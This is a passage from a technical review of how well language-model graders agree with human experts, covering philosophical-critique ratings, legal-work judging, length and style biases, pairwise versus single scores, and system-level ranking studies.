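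It also pools critiques of different positions, a problem the ranking error avoided. If half of the variance in the human scores came from differences between positions, a grader that gave every critique the average score for its position would have an *r* of 0.71 and an LMCA score of 71. If the share were a quarter, the grader would score 50. In both cases its ranking error would be no better than random guessing, because it would give both critiques in every pair the same score. Reporting a within-position correlation as well would reveal such a grader.

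Cooper and colleagues estimate that noise in the human ratings limits LMCA scores to about 85. This corresponds to a reliability of 0.72, so a model with a score of 70 would correlate at about 0.82 with noise-free ratings. The estimate is rougher for the whole collection than for the part with several raters. The collection has 2,140 ratings for 1,461 critiques, so at least 782 critiques have only one rating, and their "average of the experts" is a single person's score.

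Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best index score in August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. The index also includes the other two benchmarks, so this score is not a correlation of 0.736 with the experts. Each of those benchmarks can contribute at most 20 points, so the model's LMCA score was at least (73.6 − 40)/0.6 = 56. Cooper and colleagues describe the highest LMCA scores as still well below the ceiling and loosely estimate that they will begin to level off around August 2027. DTBench is already close to its limit, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly.

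Three measures are now used on the same collection. The leaderboard uses *r*, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* uses the custom loss on a shared subset of 763 critiques. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes a grader fine-tuned on LMCA, relies mainly on the weighted pairwise ranking error. Comparing results across the three measures would require the individual scores.

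### One main rater and a selected set of critiques

Agreement with LMCA is largely agreement with Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the later version. Other experts independently gave similar scores in the rating test, which is good reason to trust hers. But the four people who did most of the rating belong to the same team at Redwood Research, and philosophers trained elsewhere might treat intuitions or objections already taken into account differently. A few hundred ratings by outsiders would test this better than more ratings from the team.

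Rechecking human scores that disagree with a model grader's biases the corrected scores towards that grader. Suppose each critique is either good or bad, a human rater misjudges 10% of them, and two graders each misjudge 20%, all independently. Each grader then agrees with the human on 74% of critiques. If the human rechecks every disagreement with one grader and corrects any mistakes she finds, her agreement with that grader rises to 82% and with the other to 79%, although both graders are right 80% of the time. The gap arises because she doesn't review the mistakes she shares with the first grader. The effect in LMCA is probably smaller, because Cooper rechecked only her largest disagreements. Researchers can measure the effect because the collection still includes the original ratings.

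Choosing critiques on which graders disagree has the opposite effect. When two such graders disagree about whether a critique is good, exactly one of them is wrong, so on these critiques they are right only half the time on average. A third grader with independent errors is still right 80% of the time. Models released after the selection could therefore look better than the older ones partly because they weren't used to choose the critiques. New models probably share many of the old ones' errors, which would weaken the effect.

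As the paper warns, a grader could also score higher by relying on style cues that separate strong human-written critiques from weak model-written ones. The raters may have used the same cues. If they scored critiques that sounded machine-written lower because they expected less of them, a grader with the same bias would agree with them more closely. Reporting each measure separately for human-written and model-written critiques would remove most of this advantage, and the earlier collection is split about evenly between the two.

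### Counterexamples to definitions

A smaller study, *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), checks a grader on a narrower philosophical skill. For each of 20 concepts, a person supplied a simple definition, such as "A game is an activity done for fun". One instance of a language model proposed a counterexample, another revised the definition to address it, and the process repeated.

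Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, judged whether each counterexample was valid. To check its judgments, five people with training in philosophy or linguistics (the two researchers and three graduate students) judged 60 counterexamples from rounds 1, 3 and 5. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42 between Opus and the human majority and ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people.

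A kappa of 0.42 sounds mediocre, but the published figures contain more information. Opus accepted 36 of the 60 counterexamples and agreed with the majority on 41. Only one set of whole numbers fits those figures and the published kappa:

| | Majority accepts | Majority rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Opus accepts | 17 | 19 |
| Opus rejects | 0 | 24 |

Opus accepted 36 counterexamples, including all 17 that the majority of people accepted, so all the disagreement came from its lower standard. No grader that accepted 36 could have had a higher kappa with the majority. Using Opus to discard bad counterexamples would have removed none that the majority accepted, but about half of those left would still have been bad by the majority's standard. Because the sample had only 17 good counterexamples, Opus could still miss up to a fifth of good ones in the long run.

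Opus's kappa with single raters averaged 0.33, compared with 0.27 between two raters. This is a fairer comparison than 0.42 against the range of 0.10 to 0.38, because a majority of five is less noisy than one person. The raters also scored each counterexample's importance from 1 to 5. Opus's scores had an average correlation of 0.44 with a single rater's, compared with 0.42 between two raters. Apart from its leniency, Opus matched the group's view about as well as one of its members did on both measures.

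The cause of that leniency is uncertain. Opus also wrote these 60 counterexamples, so it may accept too much in general or may favour its own work. Human ratings of other models' counterexamples would be needed to tell which. The written explanations point to one weakness, which is that Opus gives weight to appeals to authority. One counterexample to a definition of "game" described children's make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five people said this was not a game, or at least not a valid counterexample. Opus accepted it, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists, though the LMCA rubric gives no credit for such appeals.

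Drucker and Mahowald sensibly treat the grader's acceptance rates as upper limits. They also use Opus to grade chains of up to 50 rounds, written by three other models in turn. The share of valid counterexamples in these chains fell from 48% to 9%. Leniency in Opus doesn't undermine this trend as long as it is equally lenient throughout. But the human check covered no round after the fifth, when the definitions were still fairly short. By the end the definitions averaged 95 words, and nobody tested whether Opus applies the same standard to definitions of that length.

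### Reconstructing moral arguments

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) used a grader for a task with a reference answer. The researchers took arguments from three articles in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and asked models to recover either the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion. The grader matched each model's claims to the reference claims. The researchers used these matches to calculate F1, which combines the share of the model's claims that were right with the share of reference claims that it found.

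Claude Sonnet 4.5 was chosen from several graders because it best matched one person's labels on a sample of answers, with a kappa of about 0.52. Choosing the best grader on the same sample used to calculate its kappa tends to make the figure too high. With only one human rater, we also can't tell how much of the disagreement came from errors by the grader.

The most instructive failure came from the step that turned the grader's decisions into a score. One reference claim was that deception and breaking promises are both wrong. Models often gave this as two separate claims, and the grader compared each with the whole reference claim. Neither matched, so an answer that was correct in substance scored 0. Each decision was defensible, because each claim covered only half of the reference claim. Checking single decisions against a human's does not test the scoring step, so a higher kappa would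 not have fixed this failure.

The instructions given to the models had a similarly large effect. In the initial test, ten of the twelve models scored between 0.43 and 0.51. In a later test of five models, telling them how they would be graded and how many premises to find raised the average from 0.51 to 0.58. That gain is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst of those ten. Kierans and colleagues conclude that much of the original ranking reflected which models' answers happened to fit the expected format.

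The labelled sample also contained answers from only two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B. A grader chosen because it agreed with human labels on these answers might be stricter with borderline answers written in another style, and borderline answers affect F1 the most. Kierans and colleagues have no direct evidence that this happened. They propose labelling answers from every model under test and reporting the grader's agreement separately for each model.

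## Experiments with planted quality differences and altered wording

Agreement studies can show only that a grader matches people. Experimenters can also test a grader against quality differences they create themselves. If they take a sound critique and introduce an error into one step of its argument, the original is better, and the grader should score it higher regardless of how a human panel would judge the two. A second kind of experiment changes only the wording, which should leave the score unchanged.

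The two Aunt Dahlia critiques are almost such a pair. The objection in both is that a premise contains a hidden "ought", and they differ mainly in which premise that is. Changing a few words would turn the sound critique into the failing one without altering its length or tone.

These tests still depend on the experimenter's judgment of what counts as worse, and the experimenter may change more than intended. Both problems arise in a large experiment on legal work.

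### Legal work at three quality levels

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. They prompted it to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. The model wrote 50 answers to each task at each level.

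Then 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with an expert-written rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. The rubric awarded points for specific content and deducted points for faults such as fabricated material. Ties were not allowed in the paired comparisons. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

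| | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Spearman's rho with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Win rate: share of comparisons that favour the higher level | 0.542 | 0.669 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

Choices did better on both measures, by 0.758 in rho but only 0.127 in win rate. Part of the difference between these gaps comes from scale, since the win-rate gap would double to 0.254 if win rate ran from −1 to 1, as rho does.

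The rest comes from pooling, because the researchers calculated rho after combining all the lawyers' judgments on a task, about 17 for each pair of levels. If each choice is right with probability 0.669 and the choices are independent, a majority of 17 would be right 93% of the time. At the rubric's 0.542, a majority would be right only 64% of the time. The actual results were similar. Pooled choices ordered two levels correctly in 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the levels, and pooled rubric scores did so in 53% to 60%. The rho of 0.908 therefore describes the combined choices of a panel of lawyers, whose individual choices were wrong about a third of the time.

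If most lawyers prefer the higher level, adding more lawyers would bring the pooled choices closer to the intended order, but adding more rubric scores would only estimate more precisely the order that the rubric implies, which may differ from the intended one.

### What the model graders did

Yang and colleagues gave the same two tasks to eight model graders. All eight had a higher win rate with choices than with rubric scores. The table shows five of them beside the lawyers.

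| Who judged | Win rate, rubric scores | Win rate, pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.542 | 0.669 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.427 | 0.599 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.449 | 0.702 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.533 | 0.820 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.446 | 0.852 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.465 | 0.890 |

GPT-5.4's rubric scores were worse than guessing because of the deductions. Answers at higher quality levels, from intermediate to excellent, earned more points on average (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3) but also lost more (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0), so their totals were about 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 scored the excellent level above the intermediate one in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. As with the split claims about deception and promises, the problem was largely how the rubric turned decisions into a score. Removing the deductions made little difference for the lawyers.

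### A word count that agrees with lawyers

In 99.3% of the pairs, the higher-quality answer was also the longer one, so a program that always chose the longer answer would have a better win rate than any grader in the table. It would also agree with about 67% of the lawyers' choices. A given lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers only 66.2% of the time, although those lawyers mostly saw different versions of the answers. A program that only compares length would therefore pass the common test for replacing a human judge, which is whether a grader agrees with people as well as another person does.

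To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one so that it was now longer by about as many words as it had been shorter. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. On these new pairs, the word counter would always choose the longer, supposedly weaker answer and would agree with 56% of the lawyers' choices.

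A simple model separates the two influences. If *L* is the effect of being longer and *Q* the effect of everything else, then

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

This gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the original preference above chance. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the remaining share.

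*L* may not be entirely bias, either. A longer analysis may cover more exceptions, and the request for more words may have improved the weaker answers. With length balanced, the model's implied win rate is 57.0%, not far above the rubric's 54.2%, so most of the advantage of choices over rubrics might also disappear. But nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

The researchers also tried to predict each choice from surface features, such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. The AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, was 0.57 for GPT-5.4's choices, 0.67 for the lawyers' and 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini's. GPT-5.4-mini, whose choices were the most predictable, also agreed better with the lawyers. Its ordering of the levels had a mean rho of 0.611 with theirs, compared with 0.375 for GPT-5.4.

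### How far the legal result extends

With only three levels per task, a random ordering is entirely correct one time in six. The average over 30 tasks is still good evidence that the two methods differ, but it is weak evidence of how well either would rank ten critiques of similar quality.

Prompting for quality also moved all six dimensions together, whereas a real memo may be deep but imprecise. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge answers with mixed profiles, and it again did better with choices (0.58) than with the rubric (0.45). No lawyers judged those answers. It is also unclear whether the prompt's standard of excellence matches that of experienced lawyers. Those with at least 20 years of practice favoured the higher level only 55.7% of the time, less often than any other group. They may have been less impressed by length or valued something else.

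The result also depends on these rubrics. About three quarters of the comparisons between answers from two levels on a single criterion were ties. A rubric based on whether an answer mentions certain points can't separate answers that all mention them. LMCA's rubric instead measures how much of a position a critique refutes, and nobody has tested it this way.

### Why other experiments favour single scores

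*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changes in wording that should not matter could alter a grader's preference. The researchers first recorded which of two chatbot answers a grader preferred. They then told a model to make the losing answer sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering while keeping its factual content, including any mistakes, unchanged. The grader switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the two directly, but in only 9% when it scored each separately from 1 to 7.

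A low switching rate alone would not show that a grader is accurate, because a grader that gives every answer a 5 never switches. So the researchers also used answers to prompts with three formatting instructions, which a program could check. Some answers followed all three instructions, and others broke at least one. Without added style, both methods usually identified the answer that followed the instructions. When the answer that broke them sounded assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer had broken only one or two. Accuracy with single scores hardly changed.

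When both answers in a pair followed every instruction, graders that scored each answer separately gave the two the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When graders compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

Direct comparison may make graders more sensitive to every visible difference, which would explain both these results and the seemingly contradictory ones from the legal study. In the legal study, the longer answer nearly always counted as better, so sensitivity to length improved the result. Tripathi and colleagues added style to the worse answer, so the same sensitivity caused errors. Which method looks better therefore depends partly on whether the better answers in the test also have the style that graders favor.

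The four graders in the second study were open models from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families. A broken formatting rule is far easier to spot than a bad inference, so single scores may have less of an advantage on conceptual arguments.

*Peering Through Preferences* reports that preferences inferred from ratings and from rankings disagreed 60% of the time, for people as well as models. Human annotators gave higher ratings to denser answers but favoured accuracy when they compared two answers directly, so comparison doesn't always draw attention to surface features.

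### Scores that bunch and choices that waver

Single scores have a different weakness, because graders often use only part of the scale. In *Before the Action* (2026), which tests how well models propose hypotheses, 95% to 98% of the rubric scores in scientific domains were at least 4 out of 5. Kendall's tau between the model rankings from scores and those from head-to-head comparisons ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 across domains, which means the two methods ordered 9% to 24% of model pairs differently.

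*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference overall between converting a grader's scores to preferences and having it choose between replies directly. Many graders gave every reply the same score, which made every pair a tie and gave a kappa of 0. When scores did vary, they could agree with the human labels better than direct choices did. For coherence, Qwen2.5-72B's converted scores had a kappa of 0.353 with the human labels, against 0.245 for its direct choices.

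Forced choices have the opposite fault of producing a winner even when the answers score almost the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models repeatedly scored and compared the same answers. GPT-4o-mini's average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, but it still picked winners, and on many questions where the answers were nearly equal, the winner changed from run to run.

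One compromise is to have the grader assess each answer separately and then compare them. *The Comparative Trap* (2025) found that direct comparison strengthened graders' preference for wordy and authoritative answers. Assessing the answers separately first reduced this bias on deliberately misleading pairs, and on ordinary chatbot answers it also worked better than scoring each answer alone. A grader of critiques would work out what each one refutes before judging which refutes more. Anyone who applies a threshold still needs individual scores.

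### When style decides

Style may matter most when a grader can find no other difference between two answers. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, compared two rankings of models on questions with known answers, one by accuracy and one by a grader's pairwise choices. On four of five question sets, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in a different order in the two rankings. This is reassuring because correctness could not decide the choice in almost 60% of the comparisons, where both answers were right or both were wrong.

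They found that repetition caused many of those choices. Some models fail to stop after their final answer and start repeating the text. In an experiment on 500 pairs, they made one answer in each pair repeat the question and answer three times. OpenAI's o3 chose the first answer with probability 0.65 when neither answer had the added repetition, 0.29 when the first had it, and 0.81 when the second did. When only one answer was right, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

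The rankings survived because answers with repetition were more often wrong, which made repetition a useful cue. The cue would stop working if weak models learned to end their answers cleanly. Statistically correcting the rankings for length, formatting and the grader's preference for its own model family changed them only slightly. Conceptual arguments are harder to grade, because a grader that cannot follow two critiques cannot detect a difference in quality between them, just as if it were comparing two right answers, even when one critique is much better.

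### Order, prompt wording and repeated runs

The bias from presentation order can be larger than the differences that researchers want to measure. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline and estimated that the bias from unbalanced order was 1.23 times the median effect under study. The paper still favours asking graders to choose between answers over using generic rubric scores, which would not have been reliable enough with any number of test items. But reliability here means that graders rank the systems consistently, and graders who all prefer long answers would also rank them consistently.

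Even when a grader scores one text at a time, the order in which the rubric lists the score levels can bias it. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, noticed that a rubric with described score levels is a multiple-choice question. They shuffled the levels so that each appeared equally often in each of five places. An unbiased grader would then choose each place 20% of the time. On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 28% of the time and the last 17%, while Gemma-3-27B chose the first 12% and the last 31%.

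Changing the order of the levels changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts, even where the average correlation with human scores barely changed. When a grader is used to pick the best critique, its scores should therefore be averaged over several orders. For the graders that benefited from averaging, three random orders gave about two thirds of the improvement from ten. The order of the criteria in the prompt also shifted scores, which matters for a rubric with seven criteria.

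*JudgeSense* (2026) separates the effect of prompt wording from randomness by running each item four times, twice with the same instructions and twice with a reworded version. Rewording the instructions changed verdicts more often than repeating them did, and it affected ratings more than choices. *JudgeSense* also describes a flawed test that listed the correct candidate first in every pair.

Simply rerunning a grader can change many of its verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three graders decide whether a summary contradicted its source, and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well each grader agreed with itself over three identical runs. The table also shows accuracy against human labels, averaged over the two possible labels.

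| Grader | Agreement with itself | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

On chatbot conversations, agreement was lower still, from 0.27 to 0.56. With the randomness turned off, a grader gives the same verdict every time, but these graders were then slightly less accurate than an average random run. A majority vote helped a little because it cancels some of the random errors.

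### Verdicts that do not follow the criteria

A rubric may not actually explain a grader's overall score. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked graders to compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. They tested how well any linear or quadratic combination of the five scores predicted the verdict.

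The criteria left 26% of the variance in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 52% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and 71% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. With reasoning turned off, the unexplained share rose to about 60% for QwQ-32B and to between 87% and 90% for the DeepSeek model. All of these are older models, but the test is easy to repeat on a current one.

Unexplained variance isn't always error, since a grader may notice a decisive flaw that no criterion mentions, as an experienced lawyer might. But then its criterion scores don't show why it preferred one argument, and correcting a criterion may not correct the verdict. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites related evidence that models often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt.

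Rank correlations between most of the criteria were also above 0.93, so the five scores carried little more information than one. Aggregating the verdicts with a Bradley-Terry model hid both problems, because the criteria then explained almost all of the variance. This is partly expected, since averaging over hundreds of questions removes the noise in single verdicts. A stable ranking of models is therefore no evidence that the grader followed the rubric on any one argument.

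For LMCA, researchers could run the same regression to predict a grader's overall scores from its strength, centrality and correctness scores. The product of strength and centrality should explain most of the variation in overall scores.

### A grader trained on expert ratings

LMCA shows how authorship can serve as a proxy for quality. Suppose people wrote half the critiques in a collection and models wrote the other half, and 80% of the human-written critiques are strong but only 20% of the model-written ones are. A program that recognises who wrote each critique, and labels every human-written one strong and every model-written one weak, would agree with perfect labels 80% of the time, for a kappa of 0.60.

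*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests whether training on expert ratings teaches a grader anything more than such cues. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B to rate a critique with one digit from 0 to 9, without writing reasoning first. The final score is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each. Training rewarded digits near the expert's score as well as the exact one, to reflect the uncertainty in that score.

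On held-out critiques, training lowered the weighted pairwise ranking error in all five data splits and closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from weak critiques. The next table covers the critiques in one split that the expert scored 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the worthless critiques | Number | Original model's mean score | Original model, scored 0.9 or more | Trained model, scored 0.9 or more |
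|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model may have given higher ratings to critiques written in the fluent, confident style of other models. But the difference between 29% and 10% is only about 17 critiques versus 4, and its 95% interval is roughly 5 to 34 percentage points. LMCA also includes some model-written critiques that were chosen because graders overrated them, so these could be unusually misleading for reasons other than style.

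The two zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because a grader that had only learned to avoid extreme scores would also never give a worthless critique a 0.9. The lower ranking error is more convincing, since a general fall in scores wouldn't affect it.

To test the role of style, the researchers had the critiques rewritten and translated into Mandarin. The trained model kept its advantage over the original on the rewritten critiques. On the translations, it did worse than the original in two of the five splits. Longer training on one split suggests that the researchers had simply stopped too early:

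| Weighted pairwise ranking error, one split | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| After three passes through the training data | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| After twelve passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

These results make it unlikely that the model only memorised phrases. They don't rule out that it relies on cues that survive a faithful paraphrase, such as a critique's length, the number of points it makes, or a stock objection that models tend to raise against any position.

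The original model's scores hardly changed under paraphrase either, even though it had scored 29% of the worthless model-written critiques at 0.9 or higher. A grader's scores can therefore be very stable under rewording and still be badly wrong.

### Edits that should change the score

Tests of a grader's stability should be paired with tests of whether it reacts when it should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven graders on both. The researchers set each grader's threshold for counting a verdict as changed so that it held steady on at least 90% of irrelevant edits. On average, the graders then held steady on 94.5% of irrelevant edits but reacted to only 31.9% of edits that changed the quality being tested. The best grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, reacted to 56.1% of them.

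Neither rate means much without the other. A grader that gives every critique 0.5 is perfectly steady, and one that scores at random reacts to nearly everything. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) accordingly combines edits that should change the label with paraphrases, reformatting and changes of length. For critiques, a set of checks could look like this:

| Edit | What the strength score should do | What a failure suggests |
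|---|---|---|
| Change the order of critiques or score levels | Stay the same | Preference for a place in the prompt |
| Paraphrase or translate | Stay the same | Dependence on particular wording |
| Add length or confidence without content | Stay the same | Preference for a style |
| Break one step, keeping length and tone | Fall | Failure to follow the argument |
| Change the position so that the critique misses it | Fall | Grading the critique without the position |

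The program that recognises authors would pass the third check if the added text still sounded like the same author, but it would fail the last two. The word counter would fail the third.

A model asked to weaken an argument by breaking a step may also make it vaguer or shorter, and the grader could react to that instead. An expert should therefore confirm that the edited critique fails for the intended reason. This is usually much easier than scoring a critique from 0 to 1, so a few experts can check many edits.

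Changing the position instead of the critique avoids the difficulty altogether, because the critique's wording stays the same. If Alice adds a sentence limiting her claim to finite cases, Bob's objection that utilitarianism has trouble with infinite amounts of good loses nearly all its relevance. A grader that then lowers the objection's score cannot be responding to its style.

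## Whether measured agreement predicts usefulness

Agreement with human scores is useful mainly for predicting how well a grader will do its job. Researchers can test the prediction by using the grader and checking whether it ranks models correctly, picks good answers, or improves a model trained on its grades. Most of these tests concern machine translation, chatbot answers or exam questions rather than arguments. Their numerical results may not apply to philosophical critiques, but the statistical reasons behind many of those results should.

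### Why averages can be right when single grades are not

Graders can agree with humans much more closely on the average score of each model that wrote the arguments (system-level agreement) than on single arguments (item-level agreement), because averaging reduces random errors.

Suppose two models each write 400 critiques. The true quality of each model's critiques has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the grader adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. The grader's scores for individual critiques have a correlation of only 0.56 with true quality. If one model's critiques are better by 0.025 on average, the difference between the grader's two averages has a standard error of about 0.013, and the grader has a 97.5% chance of ranking the better model first.

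If the grader is also biased toward the weaker model's style and adds 0.03 to the score of each of its critiques, it will rank the weaker model higher about 65% of the time. More data makes this error more likely, and with 10,000 critiques per model it would occur 97.5% of the time. A test on single critiques would hardly detect the bias, because the item-level correlation falls only from 0.56 to 0.55.

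### Pairs of translation systems

Translation researchers used to validate graders by correlating the graders' average scores for whole systems with people's. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that one very bad system can inflate such a correlation. If people give five systems averages of 0.53, 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.10, and a grader reverses the scores of the top four but gives the last the same score, Pearson's *r* is 0.99 even though the grader has ordered only four of the ten pairs correctly.

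Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, therefore counted how often a grader and human raters preferred the same system in a pair, which is pairwise accuracy applied to averages. They had 2.3 million human ratings of 4,380 systems, typically covering about 500 sentences per system. The table shows three of their graders. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings, while ChrF and BLEU measure how much of the text overlaps with a human translation.

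| Grader | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 pairs with a significant human difference | 78 of those, from parliamentary discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% | 93.6% |
| ChrF | 75.6% | 89.5% | 57.7% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% | 61.5% |

COMET's 83.4% accuracy understates how good it is, because the figure includes pairs that people could not reliably separate. Its accuracy on those pairs works out at about 70%, but their human order is partly luck. The last column shows that high overall accuracy may not transfer to a particular domain, since ChrF orders nine in ten pairs correctly overall but does little better than chance on parliamentary discussions.

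Counting every pair as simply right or wrong also wastes information. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confident the people and the grader are:

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\lvert p^h_{ij}-p^g_{ij}\rvert\right).$$

*N* is again the number of pairs. To find $p^h_{ij}$, researchers repeatedly shuffle each sentence's human scores between the two systems and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that people clearly prefer system *i*, near 1 that they clearly prefer *j*, and 0.5 that they cannot tell which is better. $p^g_{ij}$ is the same quantity for the grader. If the values are 0.48 for people and 0.52 for the grader, ordinary pairwise accuracy counts an error, while the soft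 version gives a credit of 0.96.

Soft pairwise accuracy separates graders better than ordinary pairwise accuracy. On one English–German test, 21 graders had only 11 different ordinary scores but 21 different soft scores. Across six tests, the soft version gave 31% more statistically significant differences between graders. The organisers of the main annual competition for translation graders made it their official system-level measure in 2024, according to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026). It would suit argument graders too, since a comparison of six models has only 15 pairs, which allows few different ordinary scores.

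The measure penalises a grader for being more certain than the human raters, even when the grader is right. This is reasonable if the human scores are precise, but if they come from a few noisy raters, a better grader should be more certain than the raters, and ordinary pairwise accuracy is a fairer measure.

### Rankings of language models

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 graders: ten language models with four prompts each, and eight reward models, which are trained on human preferences to return a single number. Each grader scored 63 systems' answers to 500 instructions. The study then compared each grader's ranking of the systems with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers.

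The best grader reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, which means it ordered about 91% of pairs of systems as the voters did. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. The graders that did best on single answers were not always the best at ranking systems. The wording of the task mattered almost as much as the choice of model, and asking for a score usually worked better than asking for a comparison with a fixed baseline answer.

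Gera and colleagues also measured each grader's bias towards each system. Most graders overrated one model, Athene-70B, so strongly that they often placed it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank from the graders was 38th. Rankings tended to be worse when a grader's biases varied more between systems (*r* = −0.56) and better when it exaggerated the gap between strong and weak systems (*r* = 0.55). The second result is another reason not to require a grader to match human confidence.

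Among 63 systems, many pairs differ widely in ability and are easy to rank. But developers often compare a model with a slightly improved version of itself. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) object to standard validation for this reason in *The Progress Illusion* and instead test graders on systems of similar ability.

The votes in *JuStRank* also came from different prompts than the graded answers. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, removed this difference by giving five graders 4,000 pairs of answers from nine models on which Arena users had voted. Before seeing the results, they predicted a median kappa below 0.6 on single pairs and a median tau above 0.8 for the rankings. Kappa was as low as they predicted, but the median tau was only 0.67.

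| Grader | Kappa with single votes | Tau with the human ranking | Clear verdicts on two models that matched a clear human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced the human ranking almost completely, although its kappa of 0.27 against single human votes would usually count as poor. It also needed fewer judgments than people did. On 22 of the 23 pairs of models with a clear human winner, 25 of its verdicts were enough to identify the winner reliably, while eight of those pairs took 50 or more human votes. The low agreement was therefore partly due to noise in individual votes and partly due to ties, which the graders could declare but the selected votes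 excluded.

Among these five graders, higher kappa went with higher tau. But five graders and nine models are a very small sample, and the difference between a tau of 0.89 and one of 0.67 comes from the ordering of only four of the 36 model pairs. The table also doesn't show that Haiku is a better judge of quality than the larger Opus, because the voters' taste is not the same as correctness.

Remeli and Hardt had a firmer reference because they ranked models by accuracy on questions with known answers. Their conference slides report a tau above 0.79 between this ranking and the one from a grader's pairwise choices. With the small grader gpt-oss-20b, tau was above 0.79 on four of the five question sets. On the fifth, a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, the grader reversed the order of 20% of the pairs of models, giving a tau of 0.60.

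On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of the questions. When Remeli and Hardt asked it to mark each answer as right or wrong, its marks put 38% of the model pairs in the wrong order. A weak grader may therefore rank models better by comparing their answers than by marking each one, although one of the four weak graders tested did better by marking. The models in each ranking also differed in accuracy by at least one percentage point, which excluded the pairs that would have been hardest to rank.

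Graders seem to agree less with people on open-ended work that has no right answers. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found that Spearman's rho between graders' rankings and human panels' rankings was typically at most 0.35, and that changing the grader often reordered the models. Agreement on philosophical critiques probably falls between that for exam questions and that for marketing ideas, because a critique can contain a definite mistake, but judging it can also depend on taste and intuition.

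### Biases that more data cannot remove

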